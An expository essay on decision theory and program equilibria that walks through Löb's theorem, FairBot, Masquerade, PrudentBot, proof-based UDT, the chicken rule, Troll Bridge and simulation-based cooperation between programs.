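A CDT program that expects to meet predictors has reason to replace itself with a different program. A UDT agent is supposed to act as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, so it should have no need to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues try to prove this in what they call "mathematical sketches".

Their simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1. It assumes that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it leads to, and that for every policy involving self-modification, another leads to the same behaviour without it. The two policies are then worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it could be indifferent. The first assumption excludes games in which others reward or punish an agent for how it thinks.

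Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in one enormous calculation, whereas a realistic agent has to trust its later self without knowing exactly what that self will do. UDT 1.0 is closer to this because it makes each choice separately, but an agent that has trouble coordinating with itself has a reason to switch to UDT 1.1. Their second theorem removes that reason by assuming that whenever a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when considered alone. The $10 and $20 example violates this assumption, which they call "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself.

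In the third theorem, the agent trusts its later self because it knows that it will use UDT 1.0 later, though not what it will choose. It expects its later self to choose the best response, so it gains nothing by modifying itself now to force one. The proof allows only modifications that change a single response and don't trigger further modifications. It also assumes that the agent doesn't undervalue its later choice just because it doesn't yet know what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

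All three theorems treat the agent's prior as given. But an agent with limited computing power starts with almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, because it hasn't had time to think. Committing to a policy based on those beliefs could be a serious mistake. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to behave as if it had updated on its later calculations whenever that would help, but they haven't yet found conditions that guarantee this.

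## Löb's theorem and cooperation between programs

Applying TDT's formula requires a graph of what depends on the agent's decision, but in orthonormal's tournament a program has only its opponent's code. If two programs try to predict each other by running each other's code, neither finishes. Löb's theorem, which explained how the malicious module Q traps an agent, also provides a way to avoid this regress.

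### What the theorem says

A formal system has axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. In Peano arithmetic (PA), the statements are about whole numbers. Gödel's coding turns proofs into numbers, so PA can express "PA proves P" as a statement about whole numbers. Logicians write this statement as □P.

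PA can establish a good deal about its own proofs:

1. If PA proves P, it also proves □P, because it can check the proof.
2. PA proves "if □(if P, then Q) and □P, then □Q", because joining the two proofs gives a proof of Q.
3. PA proves "if □P, then □□P", which is the first fact carried out inside PA.

PA cannot, in general, prove "if P, then □P". Given a coded proof of P, it can construct a coded proof that the proof exists, but assuming that P is true does not provide a coded proof of P.

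PA also cannot generally prove "if □P, then P", though most people who use PA believe every statement of this form because they believe PA proves only truths. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, says that PA proves "if □P, then P" only when it proves P itself. If P is "0 = 1", the conditional amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows as a special case.

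The proof uses a sentence, L, that is equivalent to "if □L, then P". In effect, L says "if this sentence is provable, then P". Gödel's coding makes it possible to write such a sentence. Suppose that PA proves "if □P, then P". Then:

1. If L is provable, so is "if □L, then P", because PA proves that the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, □L is provable too, by the third fact.
3. Joining these proofs gives a proof of P. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if □L, then □P".
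4. Combined with the supposition, this gives a proof of "if □L, then P".
5. That statement is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
6. By the first fact, PA then proves □L. Together with step 4, this proves P.

The same argument works for stronger systems that contain PA.

### FairBot

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* starts with a program that runs its opponent and copies the result. It cooperates if the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two such programs run each other forever. The improved version, FairBot, replaces the simulation with a search for a proof:

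- If PA proves "the opponent cooperates with FairBot", cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

Löb's theorem rules out the possibility that two FairBots both defect, each failing to find a proof because the other has failed. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". For now, assume that each program finds a proof whenever one exists.

1. PA proves "if □B, then A", because this is what the first program's code does.
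2. PA proves "if □A, then B", for the same reason.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. PA therefore proves "if □(A and B), then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

A reader gave this short proof in the comments on a later post by orthonormal, who calls the pattern a Löbian cycle. If the two programs have identical code, A and B are the same statement and one application of the theorem is enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives cooperation this way and notes that the last step, from a proof of cooperation to actual cooperation, assumes that the formal system is sound (that everything it proves is true).

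Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. If each program instead cooperated by default but defected upon finding a proof that the other defects, the same five steps would prove that both defect.

Programs that are not copies of each other can also cooperate. In the same comment thread, Wei Dai considered two FairBots, one using PA plus a sentence that PA can neither prove nor disprove, and the other using PA plus the negation of that sentence. The two systems contradict each other, but the programs still cooperate because the Löbian cycle can be completed in PA, which both systems contain.

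A sound FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent does, so it never cooperates with a defector. With the usual payoffs, an opponent can therefore get at most 50 against it. This makes a pair of FairBots an example of what Moshe Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. Andrew Critch explains in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that this is a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing which program to submit. The programs' moves need not be an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation is not one.

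One reader of orthonormal's series found the result less impressive because submitting a program whose code everyone can read is a binding commitment, and game theorists have long known that binding commitments can solve most dilemmas. That explains why cooperation is possible at all, but a commitment to cooperate with everyone would be foolish, and one to cooperate only with exact copies would rarely apply. FairBot's code is a way to commit to cooperating with any program that reciprocates, without causing a regress.

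FairBot still does not meet orthonormal's conditions. It proves that CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, will cooperate with it, so FairBot cooperates and gets 50 when it could have gotten 70 by defecting.

### A program for TDT

In the third main post of his series, orthonormal tried to write a general program that would do better. He built it in stages, each fixing a fault in the previous one.

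For each possible output xᵢ, let Aᵢ be a program that always outputs xᵢ. The first version is based on what Y would do against each Aᵢ.

1. For each i, try to deduce what Y outputs when it plays against Aᵢ.
2. Look up the payoff that Aᵢ would receive.
3. Output the xᵢ that earns the most.
4. If the deductions fail, play a Nash equilibrium strategy.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can easily tell what each constant program will do, so it fills the box for the program that always takes one box and leaves it empty for the program that always takes both. X therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. X avoids spurious conditionals because it reasons about how Y plays against other programs, rather than about what would happen if X chose differently.

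This version can fail in Newcomb's problem because the predictor may be able to work out what a constant program does but not what the more complicated X does. X then takes one box and finds it empty. X also fails against its own copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The copy defects against CooperateBot, because defecting gives a higher payoff, and against DefectBot, a program that always defects. X deduces that CooperateBot would earn 10 and DefectBot 30, so it defects.

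orthonormal's next version adds what he calls a sanity check. After finding the best constant program, X tries to prove that Y's output against X itself would give X at least the payoff that the constant program earns. It copies the constant program only if it succeeds, and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. If the predictor is too weak to understand X, X now takes both boxes and gets at least the $1,000. The check does nothing for X against its copy, because the best constant program to imitate there is still DefectBot.

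The final version has better programs to imitate. Let f be a rule that assigns one of X's outputs to each of Y's possible outputs, and let A_f be a program that tries to deduce Y's output against it and then responds as f prescribes. If X has n possible outputs and Y has m, there are nᵐ such rules. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four:

| | Response if Y cooperates | Response if Y defects |
|---|---|---|
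| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect |
| Match | Cooperate | Defect |
| Reverse | Defect | Cooperate |

The matching program behaves like FairBot. It also behaves like Newcomb's predictor, whose aim is to match the choice it predicts. The complete program works as follows:

1. For each f, try to deduce what A_f and Y would do against each other, and the payoff that A_f would receive.
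2. Select the f with the highest payoff, and call that payoff u.
3. Try to prove that if X outputs what A_f would output, Y's response to X gives X at least u.
4. If this succeeds, output what A_f would output. Otherwise, play the equilibrium strategy.

orthonormal compares each f to a deal of the form "if I deduce that you are doing this, I will do that". X finds the deal it likes best among those Y would accept from A_f, then checks whether Y will accept it from X. Prediction replaces the exchange of messages.

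The check protects X from programs that treat it worse than they treat the programs it imitates. Without the check, X's decision depends only on what Y does against the imitated programs. If Y cooperates with the matching program but defects when it detects that X has no check, X still cooperates and gets 10.

Let X play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, Y. The matching program gets 50 against Y, and no rule does better, so each program has selected the matching rule when it reaches the check. Let S be the statement that Y's output gives X at least 50 if X cooperates, and let T be the corresponding statement about Y's payoff.

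1. If X finds a proof of S, it cooperates, which makes T true.
2. If Y finds a proof of T, it cooperates, which makes S true.
3. PA can follow both steps, so it proves "if □S, then T" and "if □T, then S".
4. This is a Löbian cycle, so S and T are both provable, and both programs cooperate.

orthonormal's original wording skips part of this. It goes from a proof of S to the truth of T, and from there straight to Y's cooperation. A reader objected that Y cooperates only if it can prove T, and T's being true is not enough. Using both conditionals, as above, avoids this particular gap.

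The program behaves as TDT is supposed to in the standard problems, and orthonormal claims that it also handles one-player and zero-sum games correctly. Yudkowsky's agent sets the output of its own computation and follows the arrows in a graph, whereas this program compares other programs and imitates one of them. It needs no logical counterfactual about X, so no one has to draw the arrows first.

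### When a proof exists but nobody finds it

The argument about S and T assumes that a program finds any proof that exists. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that it may not, and orthonormal added his point to the post as a footnote. No algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. If X stops looking after a fixed time, it can miss a proof of S, so "if □S, then X cooperates" may not hold.

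Nesov listed three solutions. The programs could consult a provability oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a proof exists, but they would no longer be algorithms. The programmer could work out the length of the shortest proof of S and make X search at least that far. Or X could keep searching until it finds a proof of S, but it would never give an answer in the many situations where S has no proof. Only the second solution gives a program that someone could enter in a tournament, and it requires a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof lengths, which Critch later proved.

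### The flaw in the proof

The post now opens with a warning that its main result is flawed as written. orthonormal says he first thought the flaw was fatal but later found a repair. The flaw is in the claim that each program reaches the check with the matching rule selected. This claim is true, but the Löbian cycle works only if the formal system can also prove it.

orthonormal found the problem when he and others tried to formalize the argument. He stopped calling the program TDT and renamed it Masquerade, with the programs it imitates as its masks. Consider Masquerade against FairBot. To cooperate, FairBot has to prove that Masquerade will select a mask that cooperates. It can prove that such a mask gets 50, but it must also rule out that another mask gets 70 by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

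A person can see that FairBot won't cooperate with a defector, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent does. This reasoning assumes that FairBot's formal system never falsely proves that a defector cooperates. For the system to prove this about DefectBot, it would have to prove its own consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't do that.

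Making one search stronger than the other doesn't solve the problem. If FairBot can prove facts about everything in Masquerade's search, FairBot and Masquerade cooperate. But Masquerade's weaker search can't prove that they do, so when Masquerade plays against its copy, neither finds a proof that the FairBot mask would earn 50.

The reversing rule causes a further difficulty. A program that follows it, AntiFairBot, defects if it proves that its opponent cooperates, and cooperates otherwise. When it plays FairBot, neither proves that the other cooperates, so FairBot defects and AntiFairBot cooperates. Proving this requires a stronger system than either program uses. Dropping AntiFairBot from the list of masks doesn't remove the difficulty, because FairBot cannot even prove that it defects against DefectBot. That would require proving that no proof of "DefectBot cooperates" exists.

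### The repair

orthonormal's repair uses a ladder of formal systems. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. No system on the ladder proves its own consistency, but each one has the consistency of the systems below it available.

He first changes FairBot so that it looks for proofs of defection as well as cooperation, climbing the ladder as it goes:

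1. Starting with PA, look for a proof that the opponent cooperates. If there is one, cooperate.
2. Look in the same system for a proof that the opponent defects. If there is one, defect.
3. If there is neither, repeat both steps in the next system, up to a fixed limit.
4. If the limit is reached, defect.

The new FairBot stops as soon as it finds either proof, so another program can deduce what it does without waiting for it to exhaust its search. It looks for a proof of cooperation first because two programs that searched in the opposite order could each prove that the other defects, and so both defect.

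He then limits Masquerade in the Prisoner's Dilemma to two masks, DefectBot and the new FairBot. Masquerade works up the ladder to find out what happens when each mask plays the opponent. If the better result is above the mutual defection payoff of 30, it looks for a proof that the opponent will treat Masquerade as it treats the mask. If it finds one, it makes the mask's move, and otherwise it defects.

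The proofs need successively stronger systems:

| Match | Outcome | System used for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot against itself | Both cooperate | PA |
| FairBot against DefectBot | Both defect | PA+1 |
| Masquerade against DefectBot | Both defect | PA+3 |
| Masquerade against FairBot | Both cooperate | PA+3 |
| Masquerade against itself | Both cooperate | PA+4 |

PA+1 includes the assumption that PA is consistent. Since PA proves "DefectBot defects", PA+1 can prove that PA does not also prove "DefectBot cooperates", and therefore that FairBot defects against DefectBot. This and similar facts allow PA+4 to prove that two copies of Masquerade both select the FairBot mask, and the Löbian cycle then leads them to cooperate. Against CooperateBot, Masquerade selects the DefectBot mask and gets 70.

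Wei Dai found a gap in the proof for Masquerade and FairBot. It assumes that if PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates, FairBot will cooperate. But FairBot might already have found a proof in a weaker system that Masquerade defects, and PA+3 can't dismiss this possibility by assuming its own consistency. Another reader, Benja, closed the gap with an argument by contradiction:

1. Suppose PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot defects.
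2. FairBot must then have found a proof in PA+2 or a weaker system that Masquerade defects.
3. Everything those systems prove, PA+3 proves too. It therefore proves both that Masquerade cooperates and that it defects, so PA+3 is inconsistent.
4. An inconsistent system proves everything, including "FairBot cooperates with Masquerade". Masquerade would find that proof and cooperate, which contradicts the proof in step 2.

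orthonormal checked this argument and accepted it.

Dai's other objection was that the Löbian cycle can fail if the systems have a limit on proof length. A limited system may be able to prove the two conditionals but not the conclusion. Benja's argument avoids this by assuming oracles for provability, and orthonormal expected a version with bounded searches to work too but had not yet written it out. The repaired result therefore applies only to idealized programs, and only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The proof in the post doesn't cover the version that orthonormal described for other games, though he intended to prove that it works.

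Dai also proposed a much simpler program, OpportunisticBot. It defects if it finds a short proof that its opponent cooperates, cooperates if it finds only a much longer proof, and otherwise defects. There is a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so OpportunisticBot defects against it. Two OpportunisticBots find only the longer proof, so they cooperate with each other. orthonormal replied with a version of CooperateBot that delays by first looking for a proof that 2 + 2 = 3. There is no longer a short proof that it cooperates, so OpportunisticBot cooperates with it and gets 50, while Masquerade defects and gets 70.

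Masquerade also misses opportunities. orthonormal imagined a StupidBot that cooperates with X if PA+4 proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Masquerade cooperates with StupidBot, although it could have defected and gotten 70.

### Modal agents and PrudentBot

The published successor to this work is *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Bárász and co-authors including LaVictoire and Yudkowsky. It studies modal agents, programs whose decisions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour. A modal agent's decision can depend on whether the opponent provably cooperates with it, or with a simpler modal agent already defined, and these conditions can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". FairBot is a modal agent, but CliqueBot is not, because it checks whether its opponent's code matches its own.

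The paper's main example is PrudentBot. It cooperates with X if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The first condition is FairBot's. It guarantees that PrudentBot never cooperates with a defector, provided that PA is sound. The second tests whether X would punish defection, since there is no need to cooperate with a program that cooperates regardless. Its results follow from these conditions:

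1. Against DefectBot, the first condition fails, so PrudentBot defects.
2. CooperateBot meets the first condition but not the second, because it cooperates even with DefectBot. PrudentBot defects and gets 70.
3. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so FairBot meets the second condition. PA can verify this, which leaves two conditionals: PrudentBot cooperates if FairBot provably cooperates, and FairBot cooperates if PrudentBot provably cooperates. By the Löbian cycle, both cooperate.
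4. PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Two PrudentBots therefore meet each other's second condition, and the cycle makes them cooperate.

The second condition uses PA+1 because PA alone can't prove that FairBot or PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. If the condition used PA, PrudentBot would defect against both FairBot and a copy of itself.

With the usual payoffs, the programs considered so far earn:

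| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | Its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT program | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| CliqueBot | 70 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| FairBot | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Masquerade | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| PrudentBot | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

PrudentBot gets the same results as Masquerade by checking two conditions instead of comparing masks. These results also satisfy orthonormal's third condition, including the requirement, which he marked as only arguable, that the new theory defect against a partner who would cooperate regardless.

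One can calculate what modal agents do without searching for proofs at all. The method assigns each program a move at level 0, level 1, level 2 and so on. At each level, "PA proves P" counts as true if P was true at every lower level, and "PA+1 proves P" counts as true if P was true at every lower level except level 0. Level 0 has nothing below it, so every claim of provability counts as true there. The moves eventually stop changing, and the move they settle on is the one the program makes:

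| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot | PrudentBot against its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 and above | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

PA proves that a program makes a move only if the program makes that move at every level. PA+1 ignores level 0, so it can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, while PA can't. According to Arbital, the results for complicated systems of such agents can be computed in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the system's size, and the paper came with running code.

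No modal agent does best against every opponent. For example, suppose an opponent cooperates with X only if X provably cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot and this opponent defect against each other, and each gets 30. A program that cooperated with DefectBot would get at least 50 against this opponent, but only 10 against DefectBot.

PrudentBot is also written for a single game, and its second condition refers to a particular opponent, DefectBot. On its own, it looks more like a well-designed special rule than a decision theory. According to Arbital, it later turned out to be a special case of proof-based decision theory, a more general rule in which an agent chooses by what it can prove about its options. If so, the test against DefectBot follows from a general principle.

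## Whether using Löb's theorem keeps a theory simple

Proof-based decision theory, the general rule behind PrudentBot, makes the best case for counting this mathematics as simple. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, present a version called proof-based UDT that takes only a few lines:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
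2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the agent's options. If PA proves "if the agent chooses this option, this outcome follows", choose that option and stop.
3. If the list runs out, choose the first option in alphabetical order.

When the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy, it first looks for a proof that one of its moves earns 70. It finds none, because the copy makes the same move. It then looks for a proof that a move earns 50, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates.

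The program contains a general proof search, a description of the environment and the agent's own code. People use Löb's theorem only to work out what such programs will do, so it isn't part of the program. The code doesn't refer to Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma or any opponent. Nobody has to mark where the agent's copies are, because a proof about the environment takes account of them wherever they occur. The CDT program in orthonormal's tournament already has an inference module, so a proof search adds little complexity. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the search can be run, needs no special clauses and leads to sensible choices.

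### Proofs of limited length

The program above cannot run as written, because no algorithm can always tell when a proof doesn't exist. Soares and Fallenstein therefore give it a halting oracle, which can tell. They justify this by saying that the program defines the best choice and isn't meant to be practical.

A tournament entry would instead need a limit on proof length, and Wei Dai worried that the Löbian cycle can fail under one. Andrew Critch settled this for FairBot in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

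Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length, measured in characters. Suppose the formal system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof within f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Critch's theorem says that there is then some threshold above which the system proves p(k) for every k. It has two requirements:

- The system must write numbers compactly, as binary notation does, and allow abbreviations. Writing k then takes about lg k characters, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. A million takes 20.
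- The limit f(k) must grow faster than any multiple of lg k, with an allowance for how much longer a proof gets when the system encodes it and checks it. Critch expects this expansion to be roughly proportional in practical theorem provers, in which case f(k) = k grows more than fast enough.

The proof follows the unlimited version but also tracks proof lengths. It uses a sentence L(k) that is equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof within g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g(k) grows faster than lg k but more slowly than f(k). One proof of fixed length establishes L(k) for all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about lg k characters, so for large k, L(k) has a proof within g(k) characters, and p(k) follows.

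Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy when both search through proofs of up to k characters. If p(k) has a proof within that limit, both programs find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. The theorem then applies, and the two cooperate whenever k is above the threshold. Critch also proves that programs with different code cooperate if each one cooperates when it finds a proof that the other does, and searches further when the other's code is longer.

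This replaces the oracle with a number that the programmer has to choose. cousin_it calls such a limit a "magic constant", because nothing in the description of the environment determines it. Critch's theorem partly answers this objection, since any limit above the threshold works, but it proves only that the threshold exists, not what it is. The time needed to check every text of up to k characters also grows exponentially with k. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, add that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent such as a large neural network. Critch's theorem covers programs like FairBot, and he expects, but doesn't prove, that PrudentBot and the other modal agents have limited versions too.

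### Acting against a proof of one's own inaction

A proof search also has to avoid spurious conditionals. Vladimir Nesov's solution is known as "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. cousin_it (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds it into an agent that uses an oracle to find out what a formal system, S, proves:

1. If S proves that the agent will not choose some option, choose that option immediately.
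2. Otherwise, for each option, find a payoff u such that S proves "if the agent chooses this option, the payoff is u". If some option has no such payoff, give up.
3. Choose the option with the highest payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, S can prove from the code of the game alone that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. Suppose S also proved that taking one box pays $42. Taking one box can't pay both $42 and $1,000,000, so S would prove that the agent does not take one box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take one box, and S would have proved something false. This can't happen if S is sound, so the agent finds only the two genuine payoffs and takes one box.

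The chicken rule never applies if S is sound. Its only effect is to prevent S from proving that the agent won't take a particular option.

Proof-based UDT gets the same protection from its order of search. Suppose PA proves that the agent will not choose option a. PA then also proves the spurious conditional "if the agent chooses a, the best outcome follows". The agent looks first for an option that PA proves will lead to the best outcome. It therefore either chooses a, which contradicts the proof, or has already found another such option. If PA is sound, spurious conditionals never make the agent's outcome worse.

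Modal UDT is this program written in the logic of provability. One can work out its choices with the level-by-level method used earlier for modal agents. In the game that pays $1 for output a and $10 for output b, suppose it tests a before b:

| Level | Is "if a, then $10" provable? | Is "if b, then $10" provable? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes | a |
| 1 | No | Yes | b |
| 2 and above | No | Yes | b |

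At level 0 everything counts as provable, so the program outputs a and gets $1. This makes "if a, then $10" false at level 0, so it no longer counts as provable at level 1. At level 1 the program outputs b, which pays $10, and it keeps outputting b at every later level.

A different order can ruin the result. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies agents that test possible payoffs for each option in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. Suppose such an agent tests $1 first for output a and $0 first for output b:

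1. Let N be the statement "the agent does not output b".
2. If N is provable, so is the spurious conditional "if b, then $0". The agent records $0 for b and $1 for a, and outputs a. N is therefore true.
3. PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem N is provable, and the agent gets $1.

Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of this kind are guaranteed the best result if and only if they test the highest possible payoff first for every option. If the search starts lower for some option, then in some games the agent rejects that option even though it is the best. The proof assumes that the agent has an oracle, knows its whole environment and its own search order, and faces a game whose payoff depends only on what it does.

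The chicken rule may be ad hoc. It doesn't refer to any particular game or opponent, but it also doesn't obviously follow from the principle of choosing whatever provably leads to the best outcome. A commenter on *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part I* who suggested it as a patch for the naive rule admitted that it moved further from the original idea. Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he doesn't know whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule.

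The search order is easier to defend, because every search needs some order and an agent that wants the best outcome has an obvious reason to look for it first. This order serves the same purpose as the chicken rule, so proof-based UDT does not need an ad-hoc rule.

However, the order doesn't make the conditionals trustworthy. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using the program to advise an agent that always chooses Low. Low is worth 1, Medium 2 and High 3. PA proves that this agent never chooses Medium, so it also proves "if the agent chooses Medium, the outcome is 3". If the program tests Medium before High, it recommends Medium. The order prevents such errors only when an agent is reasoning about itself and will act on the answer.

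A reader of cousin_it's post hoped for a direct test that would reject a conditional about an option if the easiest way to prove it is to prove that the agent won't choose that option. cousin_it replied that someone could defeat any such test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

### Troll Bridge

Even with the chicken rule, Löb's theorem can lead a lone agent to reason badly. Abram Demski gives an example in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Wading is worth 0. Crossing is worth 10 unless PA is inconsistent, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. This resembles the earlier game in which one output is worth 10 only if PA is consistent.

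A proof-based agent looks for the best outcome first, so it crosses if PA proves that crossing yields a payoff of 10, and otherwise it wades. Let T be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves T and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10. Together with T, this means PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. PA can also check the proof that led the agent to cross, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
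4. So if T is provable, T is true. PA can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves T.

If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing pays 10, so the agent wades.

The main problem seems to be the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Its choice to wade is less troubling, since an agent that needs proof can't establish that PA is consistent. One reader defended the reasoning by arguing that an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski answered with the example of a chess player who rejects a move because only a mad player would make it. The player may have no reason to think the move mad except that they always reject it.

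In a second version, the agent weighs probabilities, and the mistake affects its choice. It gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. It also follows a form of the chicken rule: if it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses. Otherwise it picks the option with the higher expected value, and wades if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

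Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then never cross for the sake of expected value, so if it crossed, it would be because of the chicken rule, and the bridge would explode. By Löb's theorem, the agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and it wades, however small the loss from an explosion would be. Even if an explosion reduced the agent's payoff by only a millionth of a unit and the agent thought the bridge was 99% safe, so that crossing should be worth about 9.9, it would still refuse to cross.

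Demski says that an agent that learns from experience could cross safely for a long time, find this proof one day, and never cross again, though he doesn't give the proof for that case. He also calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", with inconsistency in place of the lesion. The agent treats crossing as evidence that something is wrong with it, much as an EDT agent treats smoking as evidence of a lesion. This comparison is awkward for a theory that is supposed to recommend smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

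The chicken rule blocks one kind of bad Löbian argument but allows another. Demski doesn't recommend dropping it, because spurious conditionals are much more common than trolls, but he thinks a full solution may require an account of logical counterfactuals.

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for agents that rewrite themselves. Demski and colleagues report that it was a serious obstacle in earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. Such an agent would like to rely on a successor that uses the same formal system, but it can't prove in general that whatever the successor proves is true.

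### Cooperation by simulation

Programs can cooperate without Löb's theorem. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability, ε. Otherwise it simulates how its opponent would act against it and copies that action. He compares it to tit for tat, which, in repeated games, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

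When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates outright. Each earlier program in the chain then copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.01, a chain averages 100 runs. With the usual payoffs, DefectBot averages 30.4 against this program, but it could have had 50 by cooperating. The program averages 29.8 against DefectBot, compared with 30 if it always defected.

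In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) examines whether simulating programs of this kind can cooperate with programs that search for proofs. He uses Löb's theorem to show that his program can cooperate with FairBot. Let S be the statement that the simulating program cooperates whatever its random numbers are. If S is provable, FairBot cooperates. The simulating program then either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

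Simulation is easier to implement than proof search, and it works against opponents whose code is hard to analyse. But with three players, each program must simulate two others. With ε = 0.01, each simulation starts an average of 1.98 more, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at every step and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes how deep the simulations go. The programs must also store the results of earlier simulations, because otherwise their average running time is infinite for small ε.

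With this shared list, the programs can sustain any average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. Without the list, some agreements fail. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate, but a pirate who defects at random three quarters of the time averages more than 10.6. This is because the others' simulations show a defection only three quarters of the time, and not necessarily when the pirate really defects.

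*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an unsuccessful attempt to avoid nested simulations. A program would cooperate if its opponent was "nice", meaning that the opponent wouldn't try to exploit a player it expected to cooperate.

Like FairBot, the simulating program cooperates with CooperateBot. More importantly, it carries out a strategy that the programmer has already chosen. Oesterheld's method can turn other strategies for repeated games into programs, but it gives no way to choose among them. It is therefore an alternative to FairBot, not to proof-based UDT.

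Both approaches are appealing partly because, unlike the CliqueBot, they don't depend on small details of the opponent's code. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld said that this robustness is still an intuitive notion that papers on the subject usually don't formalize. Filan recalled a tournament with strict limits on length and running time, in which crude checks of the opponent's text were better than nothing.

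### The three tests

Proof-based UDT is a short program. It has one loop inside another and a proof search, which the CDT program also needs in some form. But a short program can be hard to understand. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots with limited searches would do, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. However, orthonormal's condition applies to the rule itself, not to how easily people can predict its results.

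Proof-based UDT also passes the test of having a single principle. It takes one box and cooperates with its copy because, in both cases, PA proves that the choice leads to the best available outcome. Starting its search with the best outcome fits that principle.

Proof-based UDT has mixed results on new cases. It handles the earlier three-player game without another clause, because PA proves that the agent does better if it and its copy both pay. Soares and Fallenstein concede that the program can fail when outcomes depend on chance, or when other agents are searching for proofs about it, because PA may then prove nothing useful about any option. In those cases the program chooses by alphabetical order, which is as arbitrary as any clause in the CliqueBot.

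## Why the answers match CDT for a lone agent and in zero-sum games

orthonormal's second condition requires a new theory to do at least as well as CDT in one-player games and in zero-sum games. He claims this for his TDT program but gives only a short reason for each kind of game. The two cases need different arguments. A lone agent has nobody who responds to its computation, while a zero-sum opponent may respond to it but gains only what the agent loses. Except where credited, the derivations that follow are original.

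### A single decision

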